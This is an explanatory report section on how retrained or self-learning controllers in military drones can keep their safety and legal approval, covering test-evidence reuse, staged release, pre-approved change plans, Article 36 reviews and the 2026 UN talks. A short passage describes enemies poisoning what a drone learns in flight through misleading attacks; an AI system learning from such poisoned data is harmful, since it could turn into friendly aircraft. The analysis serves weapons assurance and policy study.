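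For autonomous road vehicles, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software, and it requires some road testing of every version. A trend of falling failure rates is not enough, because reliability can get worse from one version to the next. This strict position suits a retrained turn whose changes nobody can explain. But 15 weeks is almost twice the interval between releases, so a programme that takes this position must run most of its trials in simulation and accept the simulator's errors.

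No general rule leads to giving earlier evidence half weight, though it seems a natural compromise. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the choice between counting all such evidence and counting none, and calculate an intermediate value. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven without failure in winter and must now drive in summer. For each season, they assume 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000. They also assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They then consider every set of starting beliefs that fits these assumptions and report the lowest resulting confidence.

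In that example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raised confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 from 84% to about 90%, with each extra winter scenario adding less. Even a large amount of old evidence could not make up for doubt about whether the new conditions were no worse.

The car's software stayed the same throughout the study, which leaves software updates to future work. For a retrained drone, reviewers also need separate evidence that the new version is no worse. The comparison of 17 fixes with 12 new failures provides a little. If reviewers began with no view about what share of the changed scenarios would be fixes, they could now be about 82% confident that the new version is no worse overall. This is lower than the 90% confidence in the car example, so the old trials would probably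 count for less.

The weight given to earlier evidence matters even more over many releases. If the fleet completes 1,600 clean turns in each eight-week period between updates, and evidence loses half its weight at every update, the total approaches 3,200 (1,600 + 800 + 400 and so on), which is just enough to support the 1 in 1,000 claim. If nothing carries over, the total never exceeds 1,600.

Programmes need to know which results an update has put in doubt. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes that engineers annotate their safety argument so that software can highlight suspect evidence after a change. In the example drone's file, engineers could mark which results depend on the shape of the turn, the drone's weight or a particular sensor. The software would then flag every result that depends on the shape of the turn after retraining, and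 a different group after a new missile-warning sensor was fitted.

### Release to a few aircraft and monitoring

The operator might load the new version onto five of the 100 drones for two weeks, which gives 20 flights. If the new version has a fault that destroys the drone in 1 turn out of 10, there is an 88% chance that the fault will appear in at least one of these flights, and the operator would lose two drones on average. With the new version on the whole fleet, the operator would lose about 40 in the same two weeks. But if the fault occurs in 1 turn out of 100, the chance of seeing it in 20 flights is only 18%. A small release therefore limits the damage from frequent faults but provides almost no evidence for the 1 in 1,000 claim.

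*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method that ties each stage of a release to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure over a limited period ahead. A programme using it would move from five drones to 20 only once the early flights supported such an estimate for the larger group, rather than after a fixed wait of two weeks.

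During each stage, the operator should track how often the turn defeats a missile, how much height it loses and how often the safety layer takes over. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses test results for the starting estimate of how well a safety barrier works, then updates it with observations in service. The starting estimate is only reasonable if testing was representative of real operations. Suppose the safety layer failed in 2 of 1,000 test takeovers and then in 2 of its first 50 in service. Adding the records together gives 4 failures in 1,050, or about 0.4%, which looks like a small change. But if the true rate were still 0.2%, two or more failures in 50 would happen less than once in 200 such periods. The tests probably did not fully represent real operations, which is hard to see in the combined rate because most of the records come from testing.

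Before the release begins, the operator should set the conditions for reloading the old version. Reloading it is not always safe, because the enemy may have learned to beat the turn it makes, and that may be why the drone was updated. The operator may then have to keep both versions off certain missions until a third is ready. While two versions are in service, crews need to know which one each drone is running, especially if the two turn in different directions.

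### Changes approved in advance

An authority can save time by approving a type of change before anyone makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical software that uses AI. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the manufacturer submit the device with a plan that describes the intended changes, how each will be developed and checked, and their effect on benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's method and meets its performance criteria.

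*Final Guidance* (2025), a presentation by FDA staff, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan for changes to the system allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of cancers the software finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and just as accurate needs no new application. If the manufacturer also wants to change the dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again because the plan does not cover that change.

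The FDA staff recommend a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A plan for the example drone could allow retraining under these conditions:

- the sensors, flight computer and list of enemy missiles stay the same;
- the turn stays within the 90° of bank for which engineers have verified the backup manoeuvre;
- survival is no more than 1 percentage point below that of the first approved version, for any listed missile or direction;
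- the new version completes 2,995 simulated turns without hitting another aircraft;
- the safety layer intervenes in no more than one turn in ten.

A new missile type, a new sensor or permission to fire without a command would need separate approval. The conditions apply to behaviour that testers measure after training.

Comparing each release with the first approved version also matters, because small losses can add up. If each release could be 1 point worse than the one before, a drone that started at 85% survival could fall to 79% after six releases, below the required 80%, without any release breaking the rule. FDA staff likewise ask manufacturers to compare each modified version with the unmodified device and to assess the combined effect of all the changes.

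The medical model has two weaknesses when applied to combat. An enemy, unlike a tumour, studies the drone's turn and adapts to defeat it, so performance criteria can become outdated between releases. Testers also lack known correct answers for an evasive turn, which they have for medical images. A combat plan should therefore expire after a fixed period, or as soon as the enemy changes tactics, and each release should be tested against newly trained attackers.

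### A-GRA and small fixed interfaces

The Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) gives a drone's mission software a common way to exchange data with the aircraft's other systems. General Atomics used it to connect Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software to the YFQ-42A's flight control system, according to Taylor in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. A ground operator switched on the autonomy and sent mission-level commands during a flight of more than four hours. According to Airforce Technology, the software delivered precise piloting commands.

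Both accounts rely on information from the companies, and neither describes how much retesting a new version of Sidekick would need. The flight shows that one company's software can work on another company's aircraft. A common interface can preserve evidence about the parts behind it, such as the autopilot. But it does not check whether a command is wise, so it could accept a correctly formatted order to turn towards a friendly jet.

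The example drone's designers could limit its learned controller to requesting a bank angle of up to 80° and a load of 1 to 6 g, at most five times a second, instead of letting it move the control surfaces directly. A fixed autopilot would carry out requests within those limits and reject any others. Tests of the autopilot would remain valid after the controller was retrained. The drone would lose some agility, since the controller could no longer use unusual motions such as pushing the nose down into a turn.

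Even a very small interface leaves a lot to test. A controller that chooses from 12 commands can produce 248,832 different sequences of five. Testers can check each command thoroughly, but a command that is safe on its own may be dangerous after four others.

| Method | What can stay approved | What testers still have to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes approved in advance | The approval process and its criteria | Whether each version meets the criteria | The enemy can make the criteria outdated |
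| Modular software such as A-GRA | Parts behind an unchanged interface | The new module, and the aircraft with it installed | Harmful commands can use the correct format |
| Small fixed interface | The autopilot and its limits | Sequences of permitted commands | The drone may lose agility |

The methods work best together because the interface limits what a retrained version can do, and the plan drawn up in advance can refer to those limits. None of them removes the need to measure whether the new turn still defeats missiles.

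### How quickly drone software changes in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the strongest argument for fast approval. Defense Daily's commentary *Lessons from Ukraine* says that systems there must receive updates within days. One reason, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, is that target-recognition software needs a continuous supply of real-world data, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and other methods of evasion. Ukrainian military authorities can select relevant data from the defence ministry's collection and let companies train their models in a protected military environment.

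These accounts show a demand for fast updates, but they cannot show that such updates are reliable because they don't describe the tests an update must pass before use. CSIS also describes target recognition, which is likely to be quicker to test than an evasive turn.

The faster a programme updates its drones, the less time it has to test each version. A three-day test is a small part of an eight-week update cycle, but it would double a three-day one. For the example drone, automated comparisons could run overnight, and a commander facing heavy losses might reasonably skip the two-week trial on five aircraft. Skipping the check for collisions with friendly jets would be much harder to justify, because it would endanger crews who gain nothing from the faster update.

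### When a new version needs another legal review

International law may also require a review of the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, reviewers must consider normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

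Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that more than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct Article 36 reviews. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can seldom judge their quality.

The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but both review weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and rejects the view that Article 36 of the protocol binds every state as customary law. Israel considers reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not accept a duty under Article 36. Buchan argues that states outside the protocol still have a narrower duty to review weapons before fielding them, because all states must ensure respect for the laws of war.

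According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two Army officers, US reviewers ask whether a weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. For a learned system, the answers depend partly on test results. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good record of telling soldiers from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". If developers cannot show that a system is predictable, reviewers may restrict it to defensive use or to stable environments.

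The protocol does not define "new", and states disagree about when a modified weapon counts as new. The table applies several positions to a retrained version of the example drone's evasive turn. The last column is an interpretation, since none of these rules mentions such a case.

| Position | When another review is due | Whether the retrained turn needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Reviews continue throughout the life of an autonomous weapon | Yes, as part of the continuing review |
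| United Kingdom | After any change in use or capability | Probably, if the turn performs differently |
| Buchan | After a material change | Probably not, if its function stays the same |
| Pentagon Directive 2311.01 | For every new or modified weapon | Yes, on a literal reading |
| US Army practice | After a substantial change in intended use or expected effects | Probably not, though Army rules would not govern an Air Force drone |

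According to Buchan, software that defends a state's own computer networks needs another review if engineers modify it to attack the enemy's networks, but a drone does not need one if engineers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. He also excludes AI that aircraft use for navigation from the "means of warfare" that states must review. A new evasive turn is more like navigation than targeting, unless it swings the drone's sensor onto a different object just before a weapon release.

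The need for another review is clearer when an update affects the choice of targets. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* argues that a software update that changes how a system selects or engages targets can make the system a new weapon. If a retrained version of the example drone could choose which aircraft to attack, every position in the table would probably require another review.

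Continuous review would catch gradual change, but it could overwhelm the lawyers. A fleet with a release every eight weeks would need six or seven reviews a year, and a wartime fleet could need one every few days. The material-change rule is faster, but someone has to decide whether a change is material, which depends on the testers' comparison of old and new behaviour. Lawyers should therefore receive the list of new failures and changed flight paths rather than rely on a developer's assurance that the update is minor.

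The Lieber Institute article starts from an exercise in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and targeting software no longer recognised them. The article argues that updates may sometimes be needed within hours, and that the Army's central review office cannot keep up. It suggests letting lawyers in combat units carry out preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve a base system while commanders in the region review modifications to it. It also calls for a clearer rule on when retraining against new enemy tactics requires a new review. Approving a base system in this way would work much like the FDA's plans, and would have the same weakness if the approval's limits were vague.

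Buchan argues that a state must also review its weapons again when its legal obligations change, even if the software has not changed. Anews reports in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) that parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but not to negotiate a binding treaty at once. The Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. If states adopt one, reviewers will have to decide how predictable a weapon must remain after each update.

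## Deciding whether a weapon may learn on board in the field

A drone that changes its own learned parameters in service skips the whole update procedure, because nobody can compare the old and new versions before the new one flies. Aircraft have adjusted their own controls in flight since the 1960s, some of them safely, but they were mostly correcting an error they could measure many times a second. A drone that learned from missile attacks would get one doubtful result from each attack it survived and none from an attack that destroyed it. The evidence so far supports small, bounded adjustments to flight control, but not on-board learning of combat tactics.

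### What adaptive flight control has shown

Many adaptive controllers change a gain, the multiplier that sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Let $e$ be the error in the drone's bank angle, $k$ the gain, and $b$ the effect of the control surfaces. In a simple model, the error one step later is

$$e_{\text{next}}=(1-kb)\,e$$

If $kb$ is 0.5, a 10° error shrinks to 5° and then to 2.5°. If $kb$ is 2.2, the drone overshoots to −12°, then to +14.4°, and the swings keep growing. The error shrinks towards zero only if $kb$ stays between 0 and 2. Control surfaces have more effect in fast, dense air, so the gain $k$ has to fall as $b$ rises.

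The X-15, a rocket aircraft that flew to the edge of space, experienced very large changes in $b$ on every flight. On the third X-15, a controller called the MH-96 raised its own gains until a small, steady oscillation appeared, then held them near that point, within preset limits. It stored nothing between flights. On 15 November 1967, after an electrical disturbance and a drift in heading, the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It recovered at roughly 120,000 feet, but the controller then began to swing the tail surfaces back and forth, and its gain stayed too high as the air thickened. The aircraft pitched violently and broke apart, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

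The adaptive controller did not cause the spin, but its oscillation prevented a recovery that might otherwise have been possible. The aircraft had returned from 64 earlier flights. Even if those flights were a random sample of conditions, they would rule out only loss rates above about 4.6%.

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural networks adjusted their own weights in flight. The networks added corrections to the ordinary control commands, a limiter capped the corrections, and the pilot could switch the networks off. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 on flights in which the control software imitated a failure that engineers had chosen in advance, holding one tail surface still. With the networks adapting, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch but became more prone to a roll oscillation in which the pilot's corrections fell out of step with the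 aircraft.

Later drones have coped with damage and wind. In a 2008 test for DARPA, an adaptive controller landed a scale model of an F/A-18 after more than half of one wing was deliberately detached. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022), O'Connell, Shi and colleagues trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data from a small four-rotor drone. The network stayed fixed in flight, and the controller changed only a few coefficients that combined the network's outputs into a wind correction. The drone then tracked its course accurately in winds of up to 12 metres a second. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), Pan, Xing and colleagues went further and retrained a small drone's controller during operation, within about five seconds of a disturbance. The drone's hovering error was up to 81% lower than with an established adaptive method.

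All these aircraft could compare their actual motion with the intended motion. At 50 measurements a second, ten seconds of flight gives 500 comparisons, so a bad adjustment shows up almost at once.

### Why learning in combat is harder to assure

A drone destroyed in combat cannot learn from the encounter, so the surviving drones have a biased set of examples. Suppose each of 100 drones meets one missile. Half turn left, which defeats 90% of missiles, and half turn right, which defeats 50%. On average, 45 of the first group and 25 of the second survive. Each survivor has recorded only a successful turn, so none could learn from its own data that turning right is worse, but the operator could see this by counting the aircraft missing from each group.

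Survival is also an unreliable sign that a manoeuvre worked. A missile may miss because its sensor failed or because the enemy fired from too far away. If 30% of missiles would miss a drone that flew straight, and a fault stopped 100 drones from turning, about 30 would still survive. Software that rewarded survival would then reinforce flying straight. In a simulator, developers can replay the same shot with a different turn to see whether the turn changed the outcome, but they cannot do this with a real attack.

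New learning can also damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A toy controller with two trained numbers shows how. It sets the bank angle in degrees by

$$\text{bank}=w_1+w_2 f$$

where $f$ is 1 for a missile from the front and 0 for one from behind. Both trained numbers start at 30. A frontal shot produces a 60° bank, which is right, but a shot from behind produces 30° when 75° would be best. After a series of attacks from behind, the controller raises $w_1$ to 75 and handles those attacks correctly. But it now banks 105° for a frontal shot, beyond the 90° for which engineers have verified the backup manoeuvre. It got worse at frontal shots without meeting a single one.

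Practice on both kinds of attack would have led to $w_1=75$ and $w_2=-15$, which give the correct bank in each case. A drone could therefore carry old examples and mix them with new ones. But a real controller has at least thousands of trained numbers, and the stored examples protect only the skills they cover.

An enemy can use misleading attacks to corrupt what a drone learns, as in the data poisoning described in the previous section. On-board learning makes this easier because the drone applies what it learns before anyone can find and remove suspicious flights from the training data.

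### How the approval of version 1 lapses

Suppose the approving authority certifies version 1 of the example drone's controller. The certificate identifies the version by a fingerprint, a short code computed from all the trained numbers. Drone 37 survives a missile on its first flight and adjusts its numbers slightly. Its fingerprint no longer matches the certificate, and the drone is flying a version nobody has tested.

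| Claim | Evidence for version 1 | Position after drone 37's first change |
|---|---|---|
| The airframe can carry its rated load | Strength tests | Still valid |
| The drone stays in its assigned area | Tests of the hand-written navigation software | Still valid |
| The drone stays above its minimum height | Proof and tests of the safety layer | Valid only if the new turn stays within the layer's coverage, which nobody has checked |
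| The turn rarely ends in a collision | 2,995 simulated turns without a collision | Lapsed, because the turn may have changed |
| The drone survives at least 80% of attacks | Simulated and flown encounters | Lapsed, for the same reason |

Most small changes to the controller would probably do no harm, but the size of a change is a poor predictor of harm. Suppose the controller turns left when an internal score is above zero, and in some situation the score is 0.002. If a change lowers the score by 0.003, the drone turns right instead, perhaps into a friendly jet. Tiny numerical differences had the same kind of effect on Pope and colleagues' tournament controller.

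Drone 37's own flights cannot provide enough trials to recertify it. If it meets one missile per flight and learns after each, every version is tried only once. Even if it stopped learning after the first change, it would need about 29 years at two flights a week to complete 2,995 turns. At that rate, the 100 drones together could complete them in 15 weeks, but only if they all flew the same version.

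If a learning weapon chose its own targets and needed senior review under Directive 3000.09, the reviewing officials would have to decide how much it could change before it needed new approval. Human Rights Watch points out that the 2012 directive called for procedures to "ensure" that such weapons were robust, while the 2023 version called for "sufficient confidence". As a weapon learns, tests of its original version provide less confidence in how it will behave.

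The fleet also becomes harder to manage. Two copies of version 1 attacked from the same side will both turn left. After learning separately, one may turn left and the other right, into each other's path. A fleet of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs, and testers would have to consider each as a different combination. Tate and Sparrow illustrate this kind of problem with traffic gridlock, which arises from how drivers interact and is hard to predict from any one driver.

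Faults would be harder to trace too. Tate and Sparrow note that when a system fails to warn its crew of a threat, the cause may lie in the sensors or in how the system recognises the threat, judges its importance or chooses what to report. If every drone is different, investigators who find a fault on one will learn little about the other 99. They would also need the exact numbers a drone was using when it crashed, and those may be lost in the wreck.

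### Adjusting a few parameters within proven margins

In the simple model of bank angle, limiting the gain can guarantee that the error keeps shrinking. Suppose flight tests show that $b$ is between 0.8 and 1.5, and the designer lets the drone choose any gain $k$ from 0.4 to 1.0. Then $kb$ is always between 0.32 and 1.5, so the error shrinks by at least 32% at every step. Engineers can prove this once, and the proof covers every later adjustment within those limits.

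The guarantee holds only while $b$ stays within the assumed range. If an unexpected dive raised $b$ to 2.2 while the gain was 1.0, the error would grow by 20% a step. A guarantee is also harder to establish for a full aircraft model, because several motions affect one another and commands take time to act. Switching between gains that are each safe can then cause an oscillation, so engineers have to limit how fast the gains change as well as how far.

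Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, measured the loss in performance from such a restriction. His simulated interceptor missile had to pass within 25 centimetres of a fast, dodging target. He compared a standard autopilot, the same autopilot with a learned program that adjusted its gains in flight, and a fully learned controller that commanded the fins directly.

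| Simulated condition | Standard autopilot | Learned gain adjustment | Fully learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors in the radar signal and the aerodynamic model | 70% hits | 80% | 95% |
| Same errors, target able to turn twice as hard | 52% | 53% | 83% |
| Larger aerodynamic errors | 60% | 70% | 84% |
| New starting conditions and a weaving pattern absent from training | 58% | 54% | 92% |

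Adjusting the gains usually helped, but in the last row it did slightly worse than leaving them alone. The advantage of adjusting gains is in certification. Gaudet says designers could cap the adjustments so that the autopilot always kept enough margin in the standard stability tests, then certify it much as they do now. He describes the cap as a possible addition, so the hit rates might be lower with it.

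Interceptors without a fully learned controller hit considerably less often. If shots are independent, matching the 95% hit rate of one fully learned interceptor takes about 1.9 interceptors with adjusted gains, or 2.5 with the standard autopilot. The standard tests are also less conclusive than they seem, because they assume that the response is proportional to the command, which is often untrue at hypersonic speed. Gaudet concludes that even a conventional autopilot needs extensive random simulation before it flies. His own results come only from simulations in which the controllers knew the target's relative velocity exactly.

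For the example drone, bounded adjustment could compensate for a worn actuator or a damaged wing. The proof and most of the test evidence would remain valid, as long as testers also fly the turn at the edges of the permitted range. However, the drone could not learn a new turn this way.

### Adapting in flight with fixed numbers

Gaudet's fully learned controller is a network with memory, trained on many different versions of the missile's aerodynamics. Such a network can adapt to the version it is flying by using its memory of the missile's recent responses, normally without changing its trained parameters. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) used the same principle on real hardware. A single network with only 2,084 trained parameters flew ten different four-rotor drones, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and used its memory to adjust to each.

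This design keeps the certificate's fingerprint valid. If each drone clears its memory after landing, all 100 aircraft start the next flight alike, and a misleading attack can affect only the flight in which it happens. But the drones cannot learn a skill that their training left out.

Learning on board also requires more testing, because testers have to sample sequences of earlier events as well as single situations. If a drone remembers five attacks in one flight, and each can be any of six kinds, there are $6^5$, or 7,776, possible sequences. A programme can reduce this number by clearing the drone's memory after each attack, but the drone then adapts less.

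### Recording now and learning at base, or freezing automatically

In the most cautious design, the drone stores its flight data, and may even compute a changed controller on board, but keeps flying with version 1. After the drone lands, the developer and testers put the change through the update procedure described in the previous section. All the evidence for version 1 stays valid, and people can remove suspicious examples and account for the drones that never returned. However, the fleet has to wait for any improvement, and a lost drone's recordings are lost with it unless it sent them in time.

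A drone could also run the changed controller in the background, recording its commands without acting on them. This is an easy way to find sudden differences, such as a turn in the opposite direction. It cannot show whether the new turn would have worked, because once the changed controller's commands differ from the real ones, the recording no longer shows the flight they would have produced.

Automatic freezing allows on-board learning until a warning sign appears. The example drone might stop learning when a friendly aircraft comes within 10 km, when its learned parameters have moved a set distance from version 1, or after the safety layer has taken over twice. It also has to return to version 1, because otherwise it keeps any fault it has just learned. The switch should preferably happen in level flight, because version 1 may never have been trained to take over in the middle of another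 controller's turn.

Freezing a drone's learning limits how far its behaviour drifts, but it does not restore the lapsed test evidence for the period before the freeze. It also depends on operators getting a warning before any damage occurs. If a change makes one turn in 100 end in a collision and the other 99 look normal, the first sign of trouble is the collision.

### The argument for learning in the field

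Supporters of field learning point first to the drones lost while waiting for an update. If the example fleet meets 20 missiles a week and normally survives 85% of them, it loses three drones a week. If the enemy then finds a tactic that cuts survival to 40%, losses rise to 12 a week. Over an eight-week release cycle, that comes to 96 drones, almost the whole fleet. With radio links jammed, nobody could send a correction to a drone in the air. Under those conditions, letting the certificate lapse may seem acceptable if it allows the drone to adapt.

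This is a strong argument for fast updates but a weaker one for on-board learning. The new tactic destroys 60% of drones the first time they face it, and each survivor has only one success to learn from, which may have been luck. The operator sees all 20 attacks a week, including the 12 losses, and can add the new tactic to a simulator and train the drones' software against it millions of times. This works even when the link is jammed, because drones that return bring their recordings with them.

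The drone could also carry several approved turns. Suppose turn A defeats 90% of missiles under the enemy's old tactic and 40% under the new one, and turn B does the reverse. An enemy who knows which turn to expect can hold survival at 40%. If the drone picks one at random each time, survival is 65% whichever tactic the enemy uses, and the drone doesn't need to learn. But friendly pilots cannot predict the turn either, so they would have to keep further away.

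Battle damage is the strongest reason to let a drone learn in flight. No one at base can know in advance how a particular drone will fly with a particular hole in its wing. The drone has only seconds to learn this, but it can measure its own motion well enough to do so. A commander could reasonably let it adjust its flight control within set limits for this purpose, while forbidding changes to its tactics or choice of targets.

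Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related point in 2026 when he said that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for such weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and Hegseth ordered the department to designate it a supply-chain risk. Frontier models are large, general systems that work mainly with text and computer code. They are not manoeuvre controllers, so Amodei's statement is not evidence for or against the reliability of a small network that has learned one defensive turn.

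### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed the ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons mentioned in the previous section. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines these as weapons whose design or use prevents a human user from understanding, predicting and explaining how they function and what effects they have. The ICRC bases its argument on existing law, which already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. It argues that firing a weapon whose output the user cannot predict would amount to firing blind. It is most concerned about cases where machine learning can change how the weapon functions after an attack has begun.

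The proposal would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships or radars, and only where no civilians are present. States would also have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off where feasible, and a weapon without such control would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

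None of this applies to the example drone, because an operator chooses its targets. The ICRC states that autonomy in navigation alone does not make a system an autonomous weapon. The proposed ban would therefore not cover on-board learning of a defensive turn, even if that learning were reckless. If the drone selected enemy fighters by itself, the proposal would apply, and learning that affected the selection would be very hard to justify.

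The ICRC also holds that existing law already requires a new legal review when machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. If each of the 10,400 versions a year in the example fleet changed target selection, lawyers would have to do about 200 reviews a week. A state that accepted this reading could hardly field such a fleet, even without a new treaty.

The hardest question is how much predictability is enough. In one passage, the ICRC asks that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", a standard that good test statistics might meet. In another, on swarms, it doubts that a commander could properly anticipate a weapon's effects from probabilities alone. Probabilities are the main evidence available for most learned controllers. A strict reading of the second passage could therefore ban many frozen controllers as well as those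 that learn in the field, even if they picked the right target more often than a person.

In a broad joint appeal in 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric gave control by machine learning as an example of what states should prohibit. They called it "fundamentally unpredictable software", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That description fits a weapon that keeps changing its own learned parameters much better than one whose parameters stay fixed. A fixed controller can be hard to explain, but testers can run the same version thousands of times before anyone relies on it.

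### The UN talks up to November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A learned turn would not make a drone fit that description if an operator selects its targets.

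Support for negotiations grew during 2026. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). In early September, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, despite large differences between them, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) and a United Nations transcript of the session. The transcript records Turkey's view that the words "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. Turkey also refused to treat the text as a step towards a binding treaty.

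States debated the question at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November and ended early on the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites The Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits. It lists Ukraine among the states that backed or would accept a new protocol, even though Ukraine has more reason than most to want drones that can change quickly.

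Human Rights Watch noted in its analysis of the 2023 directive that the United States had opposed new international law on these weapons and preferred voluntary commitments. The United States proposed a code of conduct in 2021, but it won little support.

The compromise was the two-year process described above, in which government experts may recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. It had pointed to a resolution, approved by a General Assembly committee in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations on "an instrument". An instrument can also be non-binding, which may be why the resolution attracted more support than the binding rules did in Geneva.

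The experts' work is due to run until 2028, and its result may not be binding. In the meantime, each country decides under its own rules whether its weapons may learn in the field. Even a binding treaty using the present definition would cover only weapons that select their own targets, so the example drone's turn would still be left to national testers.
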